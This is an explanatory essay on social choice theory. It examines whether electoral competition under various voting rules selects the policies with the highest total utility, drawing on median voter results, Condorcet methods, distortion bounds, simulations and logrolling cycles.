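# Do candidates who court every faction choose the policies with the most total support?

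## Background: the argument that winning takes concessions to many factions

Economists and political scientists study electoral competition, the contest among candidates or parties for votes, largely to find out which policies it produces. Some of their work is about the voting rule, which sets what voters put on the ballot and how the count turns ballots into a winner. Other work is about what politicians promise once they know the rule. A common argument combining the two is that under a good voting rule, nobody can win on the votes of one group alone, so politicians have to give something to many groups, and elections therefore select the policies with the most support overall.

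A faction is a group of voters who share preferences on the issues, and a platform is the full set of policies a candidate promises, one position on each issue. Suppose an electorate has three factions of 100 voters each. Farmers want an irrigation scheme, commuters want a rail line and pensioners want a heating allowance. Each measure is worth 5 to every member of the faction that wants it and costs every other voter 1 in taxes. In separate votes, each measure loses by 200 to 100. But a platform with all three leaves every voter 3 better off (5 − 1 − 1), a total gain of 900. Such a platform is a bundle of concessions that gives several factions what each cares about most, including measures a majority would oppose in separate votes.

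This good result depends on how much each measure harms the other voters. If they lose 3 from each measure instead of 1, the same bundle leaves everyone 1 worse off, even though every faction got what it asked for.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four steps, and each could fail on its own.

1. Candidates want to win, and they choose their platforms for that purpose. To check: how far real candidates will give up positions of their own, or of their party, for votes.
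2. The voting rule rewards support from beyond a candidate's own faction. To check: which voters are worth courting under the rule in use.
3. Candidates therefore trade concessions, giving several factions what each cares about most. To check: whether voters reward a concession in proportion to what it is worth to them, and whether it pays to include every faction or only enough of them to win.
4. The winning platform therefore has the most total support. To check: what "total support" measures, and whether the platform that wins is the one that scores highest on that measure.

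The economist Anthony Downs gave the first step its standard form in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He assumed that politicians seek office only for the income, prestige and power it brings, and concluded that parties "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes". In his model, the government is a kind of entrepreneur that sells policies for votes. He also argued, in support of the third step, that people with an intense interest in one policy are more likely to vote on that policy alone, so a rational government gives them more attention than it gives people for whom the policy is one issue among many. But he did not take the fourth step. He wrote that no one can assume in advance that a vote-seeking government does what is best for society, just as no one can assume that a profit-seeking firm's output is best for society.

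Real parties only partly fit the first step. The textbook chapter *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* cites detailed surveys of manifestos and of policy in office, which found that parties remain distinct. Left-wing parties tend to spend more on welfare, run larger deficits and preside over falling unemployment, while right-wing parties tend to spend more on defence, cut deficits and preside over falling inflation.

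### One set of ballots, three winners

The second step depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under instant runoff voting, also called the alternative vote or ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If no one has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated and each of those ballots goes to the voter's next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority.

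A third family of rules goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. These rules usually take ranked ballots too, but use them for one-to-one majority comparisons: for each pair of candidates, the count asks how many voters rank the first above the second and how many do the opposite. A candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in these comparisons is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. (There may be none, because majorities can go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. That is a majority cycle.)

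The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and three candidates that separates the three rules completely.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts only first choices. A has 8, B has 7 and C has 6, so A wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, whose six ballots all go to B, and B then defeats A by 13 to 8. In one-to-one comparisons, C defeats both A (the last two rows) and B (the second and fourth rows) by 13 to 8, so C is the Condorcet winner.

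A wins under plurality even though 13 voters rank A last. A would gain nothing by softening their opinion from hatred to mild dislike, because plurality counts only first choices. A Condorcet method also counts lower rankings, and C wins under it because 14 of the 15 voters who prefer someone else rank C second.

*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) applies this difference to campaigning. In this example, a candidate has time to court only one of two voters. The first voter ranks a rival first and the candidate second, but might swap them. The second voter will keep ranking a third contender first, but might be persuaded to rank the candidate second, above the rival.

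- Under plurality the second voter is worthless to the candidate, because that vote goes to the third contender whatever happens.
- Under instant runoff the second voter has some value, since the ballot will reach the candidate if the third contender drops out first. The first voter is still the better prospect, because that ballot helps in the opening round as well as in a final against the rival.
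- Under a Condorcet method the two voters are worth the same. Either conversion adds one vote to the comparison between the candidate and the rival, and changes no other comparison.

So the second step looks weakest under plurality and strongest under Condorcet methods, with instant runoff somewhere between. Ogren found the same ordering in thousands of computer simulations. Instant runoff gave candidates reason to appeal to a wider range of voters than plurality did, and Condorcet methods were among the rules with the most balanced incentives. The ordering may still fail in a particular electorate. Buisseret and Prato (2024), in *Politics Transformed?*, modelled candidates who choose between a broad campaign and one aimed at a narrow segment of voters. In their model, ranked ballots encourage the broad campaign more than plurality does under some conditions, but can encourage it less where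 partisan, ethnic, geographic or cultural divisions split the voters.

### The middle voter on a single line

The best-known result in favour of the argument concerns elections in which all the options lie on one line, from left to right or from low spending to high. Suppose each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes positions less the further they move from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourite points, the one in the middle is the median voter.

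The median voter's favourite position is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it defeats every other position in a one-to-one majority comparison. Let *m* be that position and take any position *y* to its right. Every voter whose favourite lies at *m* or to its left prefers *m* to *y*, because moving from *m* to *y* takes policy further away from their favourite. These voters make up more than half the electorate, so *m* wins. If *y* is to the left of *m*, the median voter and everyone to the right supply the majority.

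The Scottish economist Duncan Black published this theorem in 1948. As Vlek recounts in *Duncan Black*, he had in mind a committee that votes on each motion against every other, so the theorem is about which option would survive those votes and doesn't involve candidates. It was Downs who predicted that competing parties will move towards the median voter. Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist who advocate Condorcet methods, distinguish the theorem from this prediction and add that the tendency Downs described has weakened as American parties have polarised.

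Two parties are predicted to converge on the median voter because each can gain votes by moving past the other toward the median. If one party stands to the left of the median, its opponent can stand just to its right and win everyone from there on, which is a majority. The first party then moves past the second, and so on until both are at the median and neither can gain by moving. *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* lists seven assumptions behind this outcome: there are only two parties, one dimension covers all of politics, parties can take any position on it, they care only about votes, voters support the nearest party, everyone is perfectly informed, and voters' preferences stay fixed. The argument does not require a single dimension, provided a Condorcet winner exists. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, shows that two candidates who care only about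 winning will then both choose a Condorcet winner as their platform.

Politicians have their own version of this argument in triangulation, Bill Clinton's strategy for re-election as US president in 1996. A candidate who triangulates adopts some of the other side's positions and combines them with their own to win voters from both sides. The same chapter treats triangulation as an instance of competition for the centre.

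None of this shows that total utility is highest at the median. Total utility is the sum of how much each voter gains or loses from a policy, measured on a common scale, but a majority vote counts only which policy each voter prefers. Suppose five voters' favourite tax rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 per cent. The median is 3, which beats every other rate in a majority vote. The table shows the total loss at three rates under different assumptions about how much voters mind a rate other than their favourite.

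| How a voter's loss grows | Total loss at 3% | Total loss at 4% | Total loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to distance from the favourite | 11 | 12 | 30 |
| With the square of the distance | 55 | 50 | 230 |
| In proportion to distance, but five times as fast for the voter at 10% | 39 | 36 | 30 |

The median rate is best in the first row, and the mean of the five favourites, 4 per cent, is best in the second. *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-maximizing Voting Weights* (Maaser and Napel, 2012) draws the general results from statistics: when all voters feel equally strongly, the median voter's position maximises total utility if losses are linear in distance, and the mean position does so if losses are quadratic. The third row drops the assumption of equal feeling, and the best rate rises to 10 per cent. Yet every voter would cast the same votes in all three cases,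 and 3 per cent would win each time. The gap between the median and the optimum can be small, and the median and mean coincide when voters are spread evenly around the centre and feel equally strongly, but someone has to establish that a given electorate is like this.

A second reason for caution is that the median result describes a compromise, not a bundle of concessions. On a single line, a candidate cannot move towards the left without moving away from the right. The farmers, commuters and pensioners with their three measures need three separate issues, and Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's conclusion does not extend to elections in which candidates differ on more than one dimension.

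### Who has made the argument

The economist Donald Wittman made the most general case. *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) argued that democratic markets work as well as economic ones, and that earlier writers had greatly exaggerated both voters' lack of information and politicians' freedom to serve themselves at their constituents' expense. Wittman's book *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) extends the case to Congress, bureaucracies and pressure groups, and maintains that nearly every argument for the efficiency of economic markets applies equally well to political ones. The analogy suggests that a rival can take votes from an incumbent with a wasteful policy by proposing one that would make voters better off, much as a cheaper producer takes customers. James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and their followers, the "Virginia school" of economics, were far more pessimistic about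 the results of political competition.

Even if Wittman is right, the fourth step requires more than efficiency. Economists usually call a policy efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A policy that maximises total utility is always efficient, but so are many others. If the question is how to divide a fixed sum of money, every division that hands out the whole sum is efficient, including one that gives it all to a single faction whose members hardly need it.

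Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studies ethnic conflict, made the related claim that politicians in divided societies have a reason to moderate when they need votes from other ethnic groups. Ogren calls this theory centripetalism and contrasts it with the view of Arend Lijphart, who would rather guarantee every group its own representatives and let them bargain after the election. Horowitz predicts less conflict but doesn't claim that the winning platform maximizes total utility. Less conflict might be worth having even if that platform is far from the best available.

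Recent advocates of Condorcet methods come closest to asserting all four steps. According to the voting-reform site Accurate Democracy, plurality winners have little need to please the losing side, whereas ranking a policy against close rivals makes every voter "obtainable" and valuable. Its *Different uses for voting* concludes that no other policy wins such strong and broad support as the Condorcet winner. "Broad" is defensible, in the sense that a majority backs the winner in every comparison, but nothing in the count implies that the support is strong. Foley and Maskin are more careful. They recommend Condorcet methods as a way to elect compromise candidates, but acknowledge that these methods, unlike rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, ignore intensity, meaning how much a voter gains or loses rather than which side the voter takes.

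### The order of the checks

Judging the argument for a given electorate, voting rule and candidate first requires a measure of "total support", because the fourth step is neither true nor false without one. The next questions are, in order, whether a rival bundle of policies would defeat the candidate's and whether votes respond to strength of feeling. Even if they do, a candidate may do better by favouring a bare majority than by offering benefits to everyone. Comparing voting rules by which voters they make worth courting makes sense only after these questions are settled. The remaining checks are empirical and cover what ballots and surveys show about support, how divided societies have fared under rules meant to reward votes from across ethnic lines, and what happened to party leaders who adopted their opponents' positions.

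## Deciding what "total support" means

The argument's last step, that the winning platform has the most total support, could mean at least five different things. To state them, let uᵢ(x) be voter i's utility from policy x, a number that is higher the better off x leaves that voter.

| Measure | Formula | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one majority | x beats y if more voters have uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) than have uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) | Each voter's order of preference |
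| Number of approvals | The number of voters with uᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the least that voter i finds acceptable | Which policies each voter accepts |
| Total utility | Σ uᵢ(x), the sum over all voters | The size of every gain and loss, in a common unit |
| Product of utilities | Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ), where dᵢ is what voter i gets if no agreement is reached | The size of each voter's gains over that fallback, in any unit |
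| Gain of the worst-off faction | The smallest average gain over the status quo in any faction | The size of each faction's gain, in a common unit |

The bundle for farmers, commuters and pensioners scores well on all of these measures because it leaves every voter better off than doing nothing would. The measures start to give different results when a policy leaves some voters worse off.

The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For a given sum, it is largest when gains are equal. Gains of 2 and 2 have a product of 4, while gains of 3 and 1 have a product of 3. The product also ranks policies the same way whatever unit is used for each voter's gains. Halving the unit for one voter doubles that voter's numbers, but it also doubles the product for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change. In a sum, the same switch doubles that voter's weight. Anyone who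 adds up utilities therefore needs a defensible way to compare the sizes of different people's gains, and a ranked ballot does not provide one.

### A majority for a policy that does net harm

Suppose 100 voters all have a utility of 4. A policy would raise 60 of them to 5 and lower the other 40 to 1. It wins the vote by 60 to 40, but total utility falls by 60 because the winners gain 1 each and the losers lose 3 each. The last column of the table shows a milder policy with the same winners and losers, where the losers lose only 1.2 each.

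| | No change | 60 gain 1, 40 lose 3 | 60 gain 1, 40 lose 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against no change | – | Wins 60–40 | Wins 60–40 |
| Total utility | 400 | 340 | 412 |
| Product of utilities (100th root, fallback of 0) | 4 | 2.63 | 3.97 |
| Utility of each member of the worst-off faction | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |

Both policies get the same 60–40 vote, although one lowers total utility a lot and the milder one raises it a little. The milder policy still lowers the product of utilities and leaves the worst-off faction worse off than before. The number of approvals depends on what voters count as acceptable. If they approve anything at least as good as what they have now, keeping the status quo gets 100 approvals and either policy gets 60. If they approve only the better of the two options, approvals match the 60–40 vote.

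A majority can favor a policy that lowers total utility. If a share p of voters gain an average of g each and the rest lose an average of l each, total utility rises when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × l, or equivalently when l/g is smaller than p/(1 − p). For a 60–40 vote that limit is 1.5, so the policy raises total utility as long as the losers' average loss is less than 1.5 times the winners' average gain. The limit is about 1.04 for a 51–49 vote and 9 for a 90–10 vote. A landslide is therefore fairly good evidence that total utility rose, but a narrow win is very weak evidence, because total utility can fall even when the average loss is only slightly larger than the average gain.

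### When a majority and total utility agree

If losers lose as much on average as winners gain, even a bare majority's preferred option has the higher total utility. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor each published work on such a case in 1969. As Pivato (2014) recounts in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, they considered two options, with each voter's utility for each option independently either 0 or 1. Simple majority then gives the highest total utility on average of any rule that treats voters alike.

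With more than two options, majority and total utility still agree if every voter finds each option either acceptable (utility 1) or unacceptable (utility 0). An option's total utility is then the number of voters who approve it. Voters who approve both x and y, or neither, are indifferent between them, so the margin of x over y equals the approvals of x minus the approvals of y. The most approved option therefore can't lose to any other, though it may tie. Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, note this guarantee in a setting where voters choose among the possible ways to pair things up, such as applicants with internships. The guarantee no longer holds in their model when a voter's utility rises with each pair an outcome shares with the voter's favourite. There may then be no Condorcet winner, and working out whether one exists is computationally hard.

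Marcus Pivato, a social choice theorist, found a more general condition, based on each voter's difference in utility between two policies, uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b). A strict majority prefers a to b if the median difference is positive, and a has higher total utility if the mean difference is positive. Pivato calls a set of utilities "reasonable" if the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of options. In that case a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. This is because the option with the highest total has a positive mean difference against every rival, so its median difference is also positive and a majority prefers it to each of them.

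The median of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of the mean. So the majority must prefer whichever of two policies has more total utility if the mean difference in voters' utility is larger in size than the standard deviation, that is, if the gap in welfare is large compared with the disagreement among voters. In the 60–40 case the mean is −0.6, the median is +1 and the standard deviation is about 1.96, so the condition isn't met, and the majority prefers the policy with less total utility.

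Pivato argues that reasonable electorates should be common. Suppose each voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve, here with one dimension for each option), and no two options have the same average. As the electorate grows, the probability that the Condorcet winner maximises total utility approaches 1. In an example with seven options and 10,000 voters, that probability is at least 97.5 per cent, though Pivato chose the constants behind this figure rather than estimating them from real voters. A similar result holds when voters have favourite positions on several issues, those positions follow a normal distribution, and each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen option and their favourite position. With high probability, the option closest to the centre of the distribution then wins every one-to-one vote and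 has the highest total utility.

The size of the electorate matters less here than it seems to. In a large random sample, the mean and the median are close to those of the underlying distribution, so if the two have opposite signs in the distribution, a larger electorate only makes the conflict more certain. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 from a policy and a 40 per cent chance of losing 3, a majority will almost surely vote for it, although the average voter loses about 0.6.

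So the result depends on the shape of the distribution. The mean and the median coincide in a normal distribution, but they often differ when a minority feels strongly. The irrigation scheme on its own gives 100 farmers a gain of 5 each and 200 other voters a loss of 1 each, so the mean difference is +1 and the median is −1. The argument about courting factions is largely about concessions like this, which help a few people a lot and hurt everyone else a little. Pivato's condition also tends to fail for these concessions, even though the full bundle satisfies it when compared with doing nothing.

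An earlier paper, *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013), has a result that gets round this problem, but only if the intensity of voters' preferences has nothing to do with which side they take. Voters can then differ in intensity by unknown amounts, and in a large population the differences average out. Approval voting, for instance, will very probably come close to the best total if utilities for acceptable options all come from one distribution and utilities for unacceptable options from another. If the 40 losers care three times as much as the 60 winners, as in the example above, adding more voters of both kinds does not help. Pivato also acknowledges that, in general, electing Condorcet winners has no relationship to social welfare.

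### What a vote count alone reveals

The economist Charles Manski objects to Pivato's description of the condition as a "mild assumption". In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) works out what an analyst can learn from a vote about total utility without assuming anything about how intensity is distributed. His other assumptions favor voting. There are two policies, the status quo A and a proposal B, and everybody votes for whichever is better for them. Utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, and the analyst knows the result and how well off people are under A.

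In a simple case, everyone has the same utility a under the status quo, and a share p votes for B. Each supporter must get more than a from B, up to 1, and each opponent must get less than a, down to 0. The average utility of B therefore lies between p × a and p + (1 − p) × a. If a is 0.7, the average is between 0.42 and 0.88 when 60 per cent vote for B, and between 0.63 and 0.97 when 90 per cent do.

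Both ranges include 0.7, the value of the status quo. Manski proves that the range always includes the status quo's value, even when people start from different levels. The supporters may gain almost nothing while the opponents lose everything, or the supporters may gain a lot while the opponents lose almost nothing. A vote narrows down how good the proposal could be, but on its own it can't show which policy has the higher total utility.

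A government still has to choose, and Manski considers several ways to do it. One is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the utility lost by making the wrong choice. In the 60 per cent example, the government could lose at most 0.18 (0.88 − 0.7) by keeping A and 0.28 (0.7 − 0.42) by adopting B, so it should keep A. In general, under this rule, it should adopt B only if B's vote share is higher than the average utility of the status quo. A society with an average of 0.7 would need more than 70 per cent of the vote to change policy, and one with an average of 0.3 would need only more than 30 per cent. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that works like this. Under a more cautious rule, based only on the worst possible outcome of each choice, the government would never adopt B, whatever the vote.

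Manski's and Pivato's results are compatible. Pivato shows that a majority finds the best policy if intensities have a suitable pattern, and Manski shows that we can't tell from the vote count whether they do. Defending a particular election result as the choice with the highest total utility therefore requires evidence from outside the count. That evidence can be rough. After a 60–40 vote, it is enough to show that the average loss among the losers was less than one and a half times the average gain among the winners.

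### A Condorcet winner with the lowest total

Even a candidate who beats every rival in two-way votes, as a Condorcet winner does, can be bad for the electorate as a whole. For example, candidates A, B and C might lead three hostile parties, each of which would plunder the other two and give the proceeds to its own supporters. A fourth candidate, D, would plunder everybody and keep nearly everything, leaving each group a little. With one voter for each party, the utilities might be as follows.

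| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Product | Worst-off voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Voters 2 and 3 prefer D to A because D gives them 1 and A gives them 0, so D wins 2 to 1. It beats B and C in the same way. D is therefore the Condorcet winner, even though it has the lowest total utility of the four. The number of approvals D gets depends on the voters' threshold. If they accept anything above 0, all three approve D, but if they require at least 2, nobody does.

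One reply is that D is the fair compromise. Any other candidate leaves two of the three voters with nothing, while D gives the highest product and the best result for the worst-off voter. Foley and Maskin defend Condorcet voting partly on a "compromise principle" that a happy medium is better than either of two warring extremes. The strength of this argument depends on how much D gives each voter. If D gave each voter 1.9, the total would be 5.7, and most people would probably accept a loss of 0.3 so that two voters don't end up with nothing. If D gave each voter 0.1, the total would be 0.3, and it would be hard to call D a fair compromise. Yet the ballots would be identical in both cases, and D would win each comparison by 2 to 1.

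Another objection to the fairness reply doesn't rely on adding up utilities across people. Instead of electing D, the voters could draw lots among A, B and C. Each voter would then have a one-in-three chance of getting 6, for an average of 2, compared with 1 under D. So before the draw, all three voters should prefer the lottery to D, the supposed compromise.

The lottery is fair only until the draw. Afterwards one voter has 6 and the other two have nothing, and those two may fight the result. Taking turns in office could spread the gains over time, but repeated plunder is likely to destroy wealth as well as move it around. If the fighting reduced each voter's utility by more than 1 on average, D would be the better choice. In this example the lottery beats D whenever D gives each voter less than 2, which is also when D's total is below 6. Someone persuaded by the lottery argument therefore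 makes the same choice here as someone who maximizes total utility, but without comparing utility between people.

It is also fair to blame the list of candidates, because a fifth candidate who offered 2 to each voter would defeat the other four and match the highest total. The original argument assumes that competition will produce such a candidate.

### How bad the worst case can be

Computer scientists have a measure of how much total utility a voting rule can throw away. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value, over all the utilities that voters might have, of

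(total utility of the best candidate) ÷ (total utility of the winner).

A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects the candidate with the highest total utility, while a distortion of 5 means that the winner always provides at least a fifth of that total. The ratio makes sense only if utilities are never negative and zero has a fixed meaning, so researchers usually put each voter's utilities on a standard scale, for example by making them add up to 1.

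On that scale Condorcet methods can do terribly. Suppose 50 voters rank the candidates A, C, B, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one voter ranks C first. C beats both A and B by 51 to 50, so a Condorcet method elects C. But if each voter gets a utility of 1 from their first choice and almost nothing from the other two, C's total is about 1 and A's is about 50. With a million voters on each side the ratio would be about a million, so there is no limit to the distortion. Plurality would elect A or B here, and it has the best worst case of any rule that doesn't use chance. Its distortion is still large, growing with the square of the number of candidates.

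Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that this ranking of rules depends on an unrealistic assumption, which is that voters never make mistakes. In the example, 50 voters reliably rank C above A although they hardly care about the difference. Alipour and Goyal suppose instead that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a voter ranks x above y with probability

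1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how accurately rankings follow utilities. A voter who is almost indifferent is then almost equally likely to rank the two candidates either way, while a voter with a lot at stake is likely to get it right.

They apply this to Copeland's method, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate with the most one-to-one wins. In very large electorates, its distortion is at most β(1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)), however many candidates there are. This bound is about 2.2 when β is 1, about 5.1 when β is 5, and almost exactly 10 when β is 10. It is nearly the best possible for Copeland when β is large. The same bound applies to the Borda count, in which candidates earn points according to their place in each voter's ranking. Plurality's distortion grows with the number of candidates until it reaches a ceiling that rises exponentially with β.

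Random mistakes help because they make the votes partly reflect intensity. Suppose the harmful 60–40 policy is rescaled so that everyone starts at 0.75, the winners rise to 1 and the losers fall to 0. If β is 5, each winner has about a 78 per cent chance of voting for the policy and each loser about a 2 per cent chance. The expected vote for the policy is then only 48 out of 100, so it loses. If β is 10, voting is more accurate but the result is worse, because the winners make fewer mistakes and the policy wins with an expected vote of about 55.

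This improves the case for Condorcet methods, but a guarantee of one fifth of the best total is still far from the best total. The result also requires everyone to make mistakes at the same rate for a given difference in utility, which would not hold for a group that follows party instructions or is unusually well informed. Some models of how candidates respond to intensity start from a similar assumption.

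### Average results in simulated elections

A worst case may be very rare, so other researchers simulate thousands of elections and look at how rules do on average. In an early example from 1984, Samuel Merrill compared electoral systems by placing voters and candidates in a space of political positions. He studied which methods maximise the winner's utility to society, according to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026). *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that Merrill and later researchers generally found that methods using voters' full rankings elect candidates closer to the centre of the electorate than plurality does.

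Voting reformers often put such results on a scale called Voter Satisfaction Efficiency. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* explains that a rule scores 100 per cent if it always elects the candidate with the highest total utility and 0 per cent if it does only as well as picking a candidate at random. (In the plunder example, a random candidate has an average total of 5.25, so electing D would score −300 per cent.) The primer reports that plurality consistently scored lowest, followed by instant runoff, then approval voting, then score voting, in which voters give each candidate a number and the highest total wins. When voters were strategic, some methods that are harder to manipulate did better than score voting.

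More recent simulations suggest that instant runoff rarely elects the candidate with the least total support, except in polarised electorates. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, simulated 100,000 elections for each of several kinds of electorate, with three candidates and 4,001 voters per election. A voter's utility for a candidate fell in proportion to the distance between them. The table shows how often instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest total utility. In the right-hand column, each voter had a 35 per cent chance of naming only one candidate, a rate based on American elections.

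| Electorate | All voters rank everyone | Some name only one |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered around one centre on one line | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| Two opposed camps on one line | 0.69% | 9.8% |
| Clustered around one centre on both dimensions | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Two opposed camps on both dimensions | 2.70% | 21.2% |

Plurality elected the worst candidate much more often than instant runoff did. A Condorcet method usually did slightly better than instant runoff, and clearly better only when the electorate was highly polarised. That advantage mostly vanished when many voters named only one candidate. McCune and Wilson point out that a Condorcet winner can be the candidate with the lowest total utility, but this was evidently unusual in these electorates.

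Mukherjee compared voting rules by the winner's distance from a central point, an estimate of the position with the smallest total distance to all voters, in a space 1 unit wide. With 5,000 voters in a single cluster, a Condorcet method, the Borda count and score voting all elected a candidate 0.049 from the central point, and plurality did worse. In an electorate polarised into camps of 55 and 45 per cent, plurality and instant runoff elected the larger camp's candidate, 0.232 from the central point, while the best of the standard systems elected one within 0.028 of it.

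An eightfold difference in distance from the centre makes only a small difference to total utility here. Based on the positions Mukherjee published for the camps and candidates, the average voter is roughly 0.27 from the centrist candidate and 0.30 from the larger camp's candidate, so the centrist is better for voters in total by only about a tenth. The candidates differ more in how the loss of utility is shared, because the smaller camp bears nearly all of it under the larger camp's candidate. In this electorate, the case for the centrist depends more on fairness than on total utility.

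Spatial simulations like these also capture only some of the differences in intensity that matter to the argument. In McCune and Wilson's electorates, a voter's loss depends only on the distance to the winner, so two voters with the same favourite position always have the same amount at stake, and no faction can give one issue more weight than other voters do. A pattern like the one in the 60–40 example can arise only from where the voters and candidates happen to stand, which may be one reason why Condorcet methods do so much better in simulations than in the worst case. The simulated candidates also stay where the researcher or a random draw put them. The scores therefore measure how well a rule picks from a fixed set of platforms, but the argument is about candidates who choose their platforms to suit the rule.

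## Testing a bundle of concessions against every rival bundle

If one candidate can choose any platform, so can an opponent. A bundle of concessions that beats the status quo may still lose to another bundle, so we have to compare them. For a few issues, we can do this with a table that shows the number of voters in each faction and what each faction gains or loses from each measure. A platform's value to a faction is the sum of the faction's entries for the measures it includes. For each pair of platforms, we then count how many voters do better under each.

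Adding up the entries assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's favoured side on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. It also requires knowing how much each faction cares about each issue. A voter who wants a new road and opposes a new stadium will accept a platform with both only if the road matters more to them. Ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 platforms, but a theorem described below makes most of the comparisons between them unnecessary.

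### Three projects and eight platforms

Suppose an electorate has three equal factions, A, B and C, each with its own project. A project is worth 5 to each member of its faction and −2 to every other voter. The table shows one platform of each size, and swapping the letters gives the others. Each total adds the values for one member of each faction.

| Platform | Gain to A, B and C | Total | Beats | Loses to |
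|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Any one project | Any two; all three |
| A's project | 5, −2, −2 | 1 | A's and B's; A's and C's | No projects; B's and C's; all three |
| A's and B's projects | 3, 3, −4 | 2 | No projects; C's alone; all three | A's alone; B's alone |
| All three projects | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | No projects; any one project | Any two |

Each project alone loses to doing nothing, two factions to one. All three together make every faction better off and beat doing nothing, three factions to none, as the argument for bundling implies. But a candidate who promises all three loses to one who drops C's project, because A and B then get 3 each instead of 1. Promising A's and B's projects loses to promising only A's, because A goes from 3 to 5 and C, who gets no project either way, saves 2 in costs. A's project alone loses to doing nothing, which loses to all three, so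 these platforms form a majority cycle. Each of the eight possible platforms loses to at least one other.

The full bundle still has the highest total utility here, but a rival can beat it. The bundle for farmers, commuters and pensioners in the opening example has the same weakness. It gives everyone 3, but a rival who leaves out the pensioners' allowance can offer the other two factions 4 each.

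If each project instead costs everyone 3, two projects give payoffs of 2, 2 and −6. They still beat doing nothing by 2 votes to 1, but they lower the total by 2. All three projects together would leave everyone 1 worse off than doing nothing.

In general, suppose a project is worth b to its own faction and −c to each of the other two. Two projects together give their own factions b − c each and the third faction −2c, so they beat doing nothing when b is greater than c. But each project changes the total by b − 2c, so it raises the total only when b is greater than 2c.

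| Value of a project | Platforms that beat doing nothing | Effect of each project on the total | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| b less than c | None | Lowers it | No projects |
| b between c and 2c | Any two projects | Lowers it | None |
| b greater than 2c | Any two projects; all three | Raises it | None |

In this family of examples, if a bundle is worth having, some other platform can beat it. There is a Condorcet winner only when the projects aren't worth having and couldn't win as a pair either.

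With more factions, the gap between the benefit a project needs to win and the benefit it needs to raise the total grows in absolute terms. Suppose there are n factions, with n odd, and each has one project that gives it b and costs every other faction c. A project raises the total only if b is greater than (n − 1)c. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) gives the same condition for everyone to gain from passing all the projects. But a bundle for a bare majority of factions beats doing nothing whenever b is greater than (n − 1)c/2. A set of projects can therefore win an election while returning little more than half of what it costs.

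### Only one platform can be unbeatable

On each issue, the issue-by-issue majority platform takes the side that more voters prefer. In the three-project example, this platform has no projects.

If every issue is a yes-or-no question, preferences are separable and there are no ties, the platform that takes the majority side on every issue is the only one that can be a Condorcet winner. *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* (Nicholas Miller, 1975) gives a short proof. Any other platform takes the minority side on at least one issue, say roads. If it switches to the majority side on roads and changes nothing else, voters will choose between the old and new platforms on roads alone, and a majority will prefer the new one. The old platform therefore can't be a Condorcet winner.

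If a bundle of concessions beats the issue-by-issue majority platform, then every platform loses to some other platform, so there must be a cycle. One such cycle starts with the winning bundle and switches its minority positions to the majority side, one at a time. A majority approves each switch, and the last one produces the issue-by-issue majority platform, which loses to the original bundle. In the example, majorities vote to drop C's project, then B's, then A's, and then to bring back all three.

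This makes the test much shorter, because only the issue-by-issue majority platform needs checking against every rival. A bundle with even one measure that a majority opposes cannot be the Condorcet winner among all possible platforms, since the same bundle without that measure will beat it. The theorem is a problem for the argument about courting factions, which says that candidates win by promising things a majority would reject in separate votes. If a platform with such promises beats the issue-by-issue majority platform, an opponent can find another platform that beats it.

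In *The likelihood of a Condorcet winner in the logrolling setting*, Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017) calculated the probability of a Condorcet winner under three models of randomly drawn preferences. The probability was only slightly higher when preferences were separable than when they were unrestricted. Real voters' preferences are not random, so these figures don't show how common cycles are in politics.

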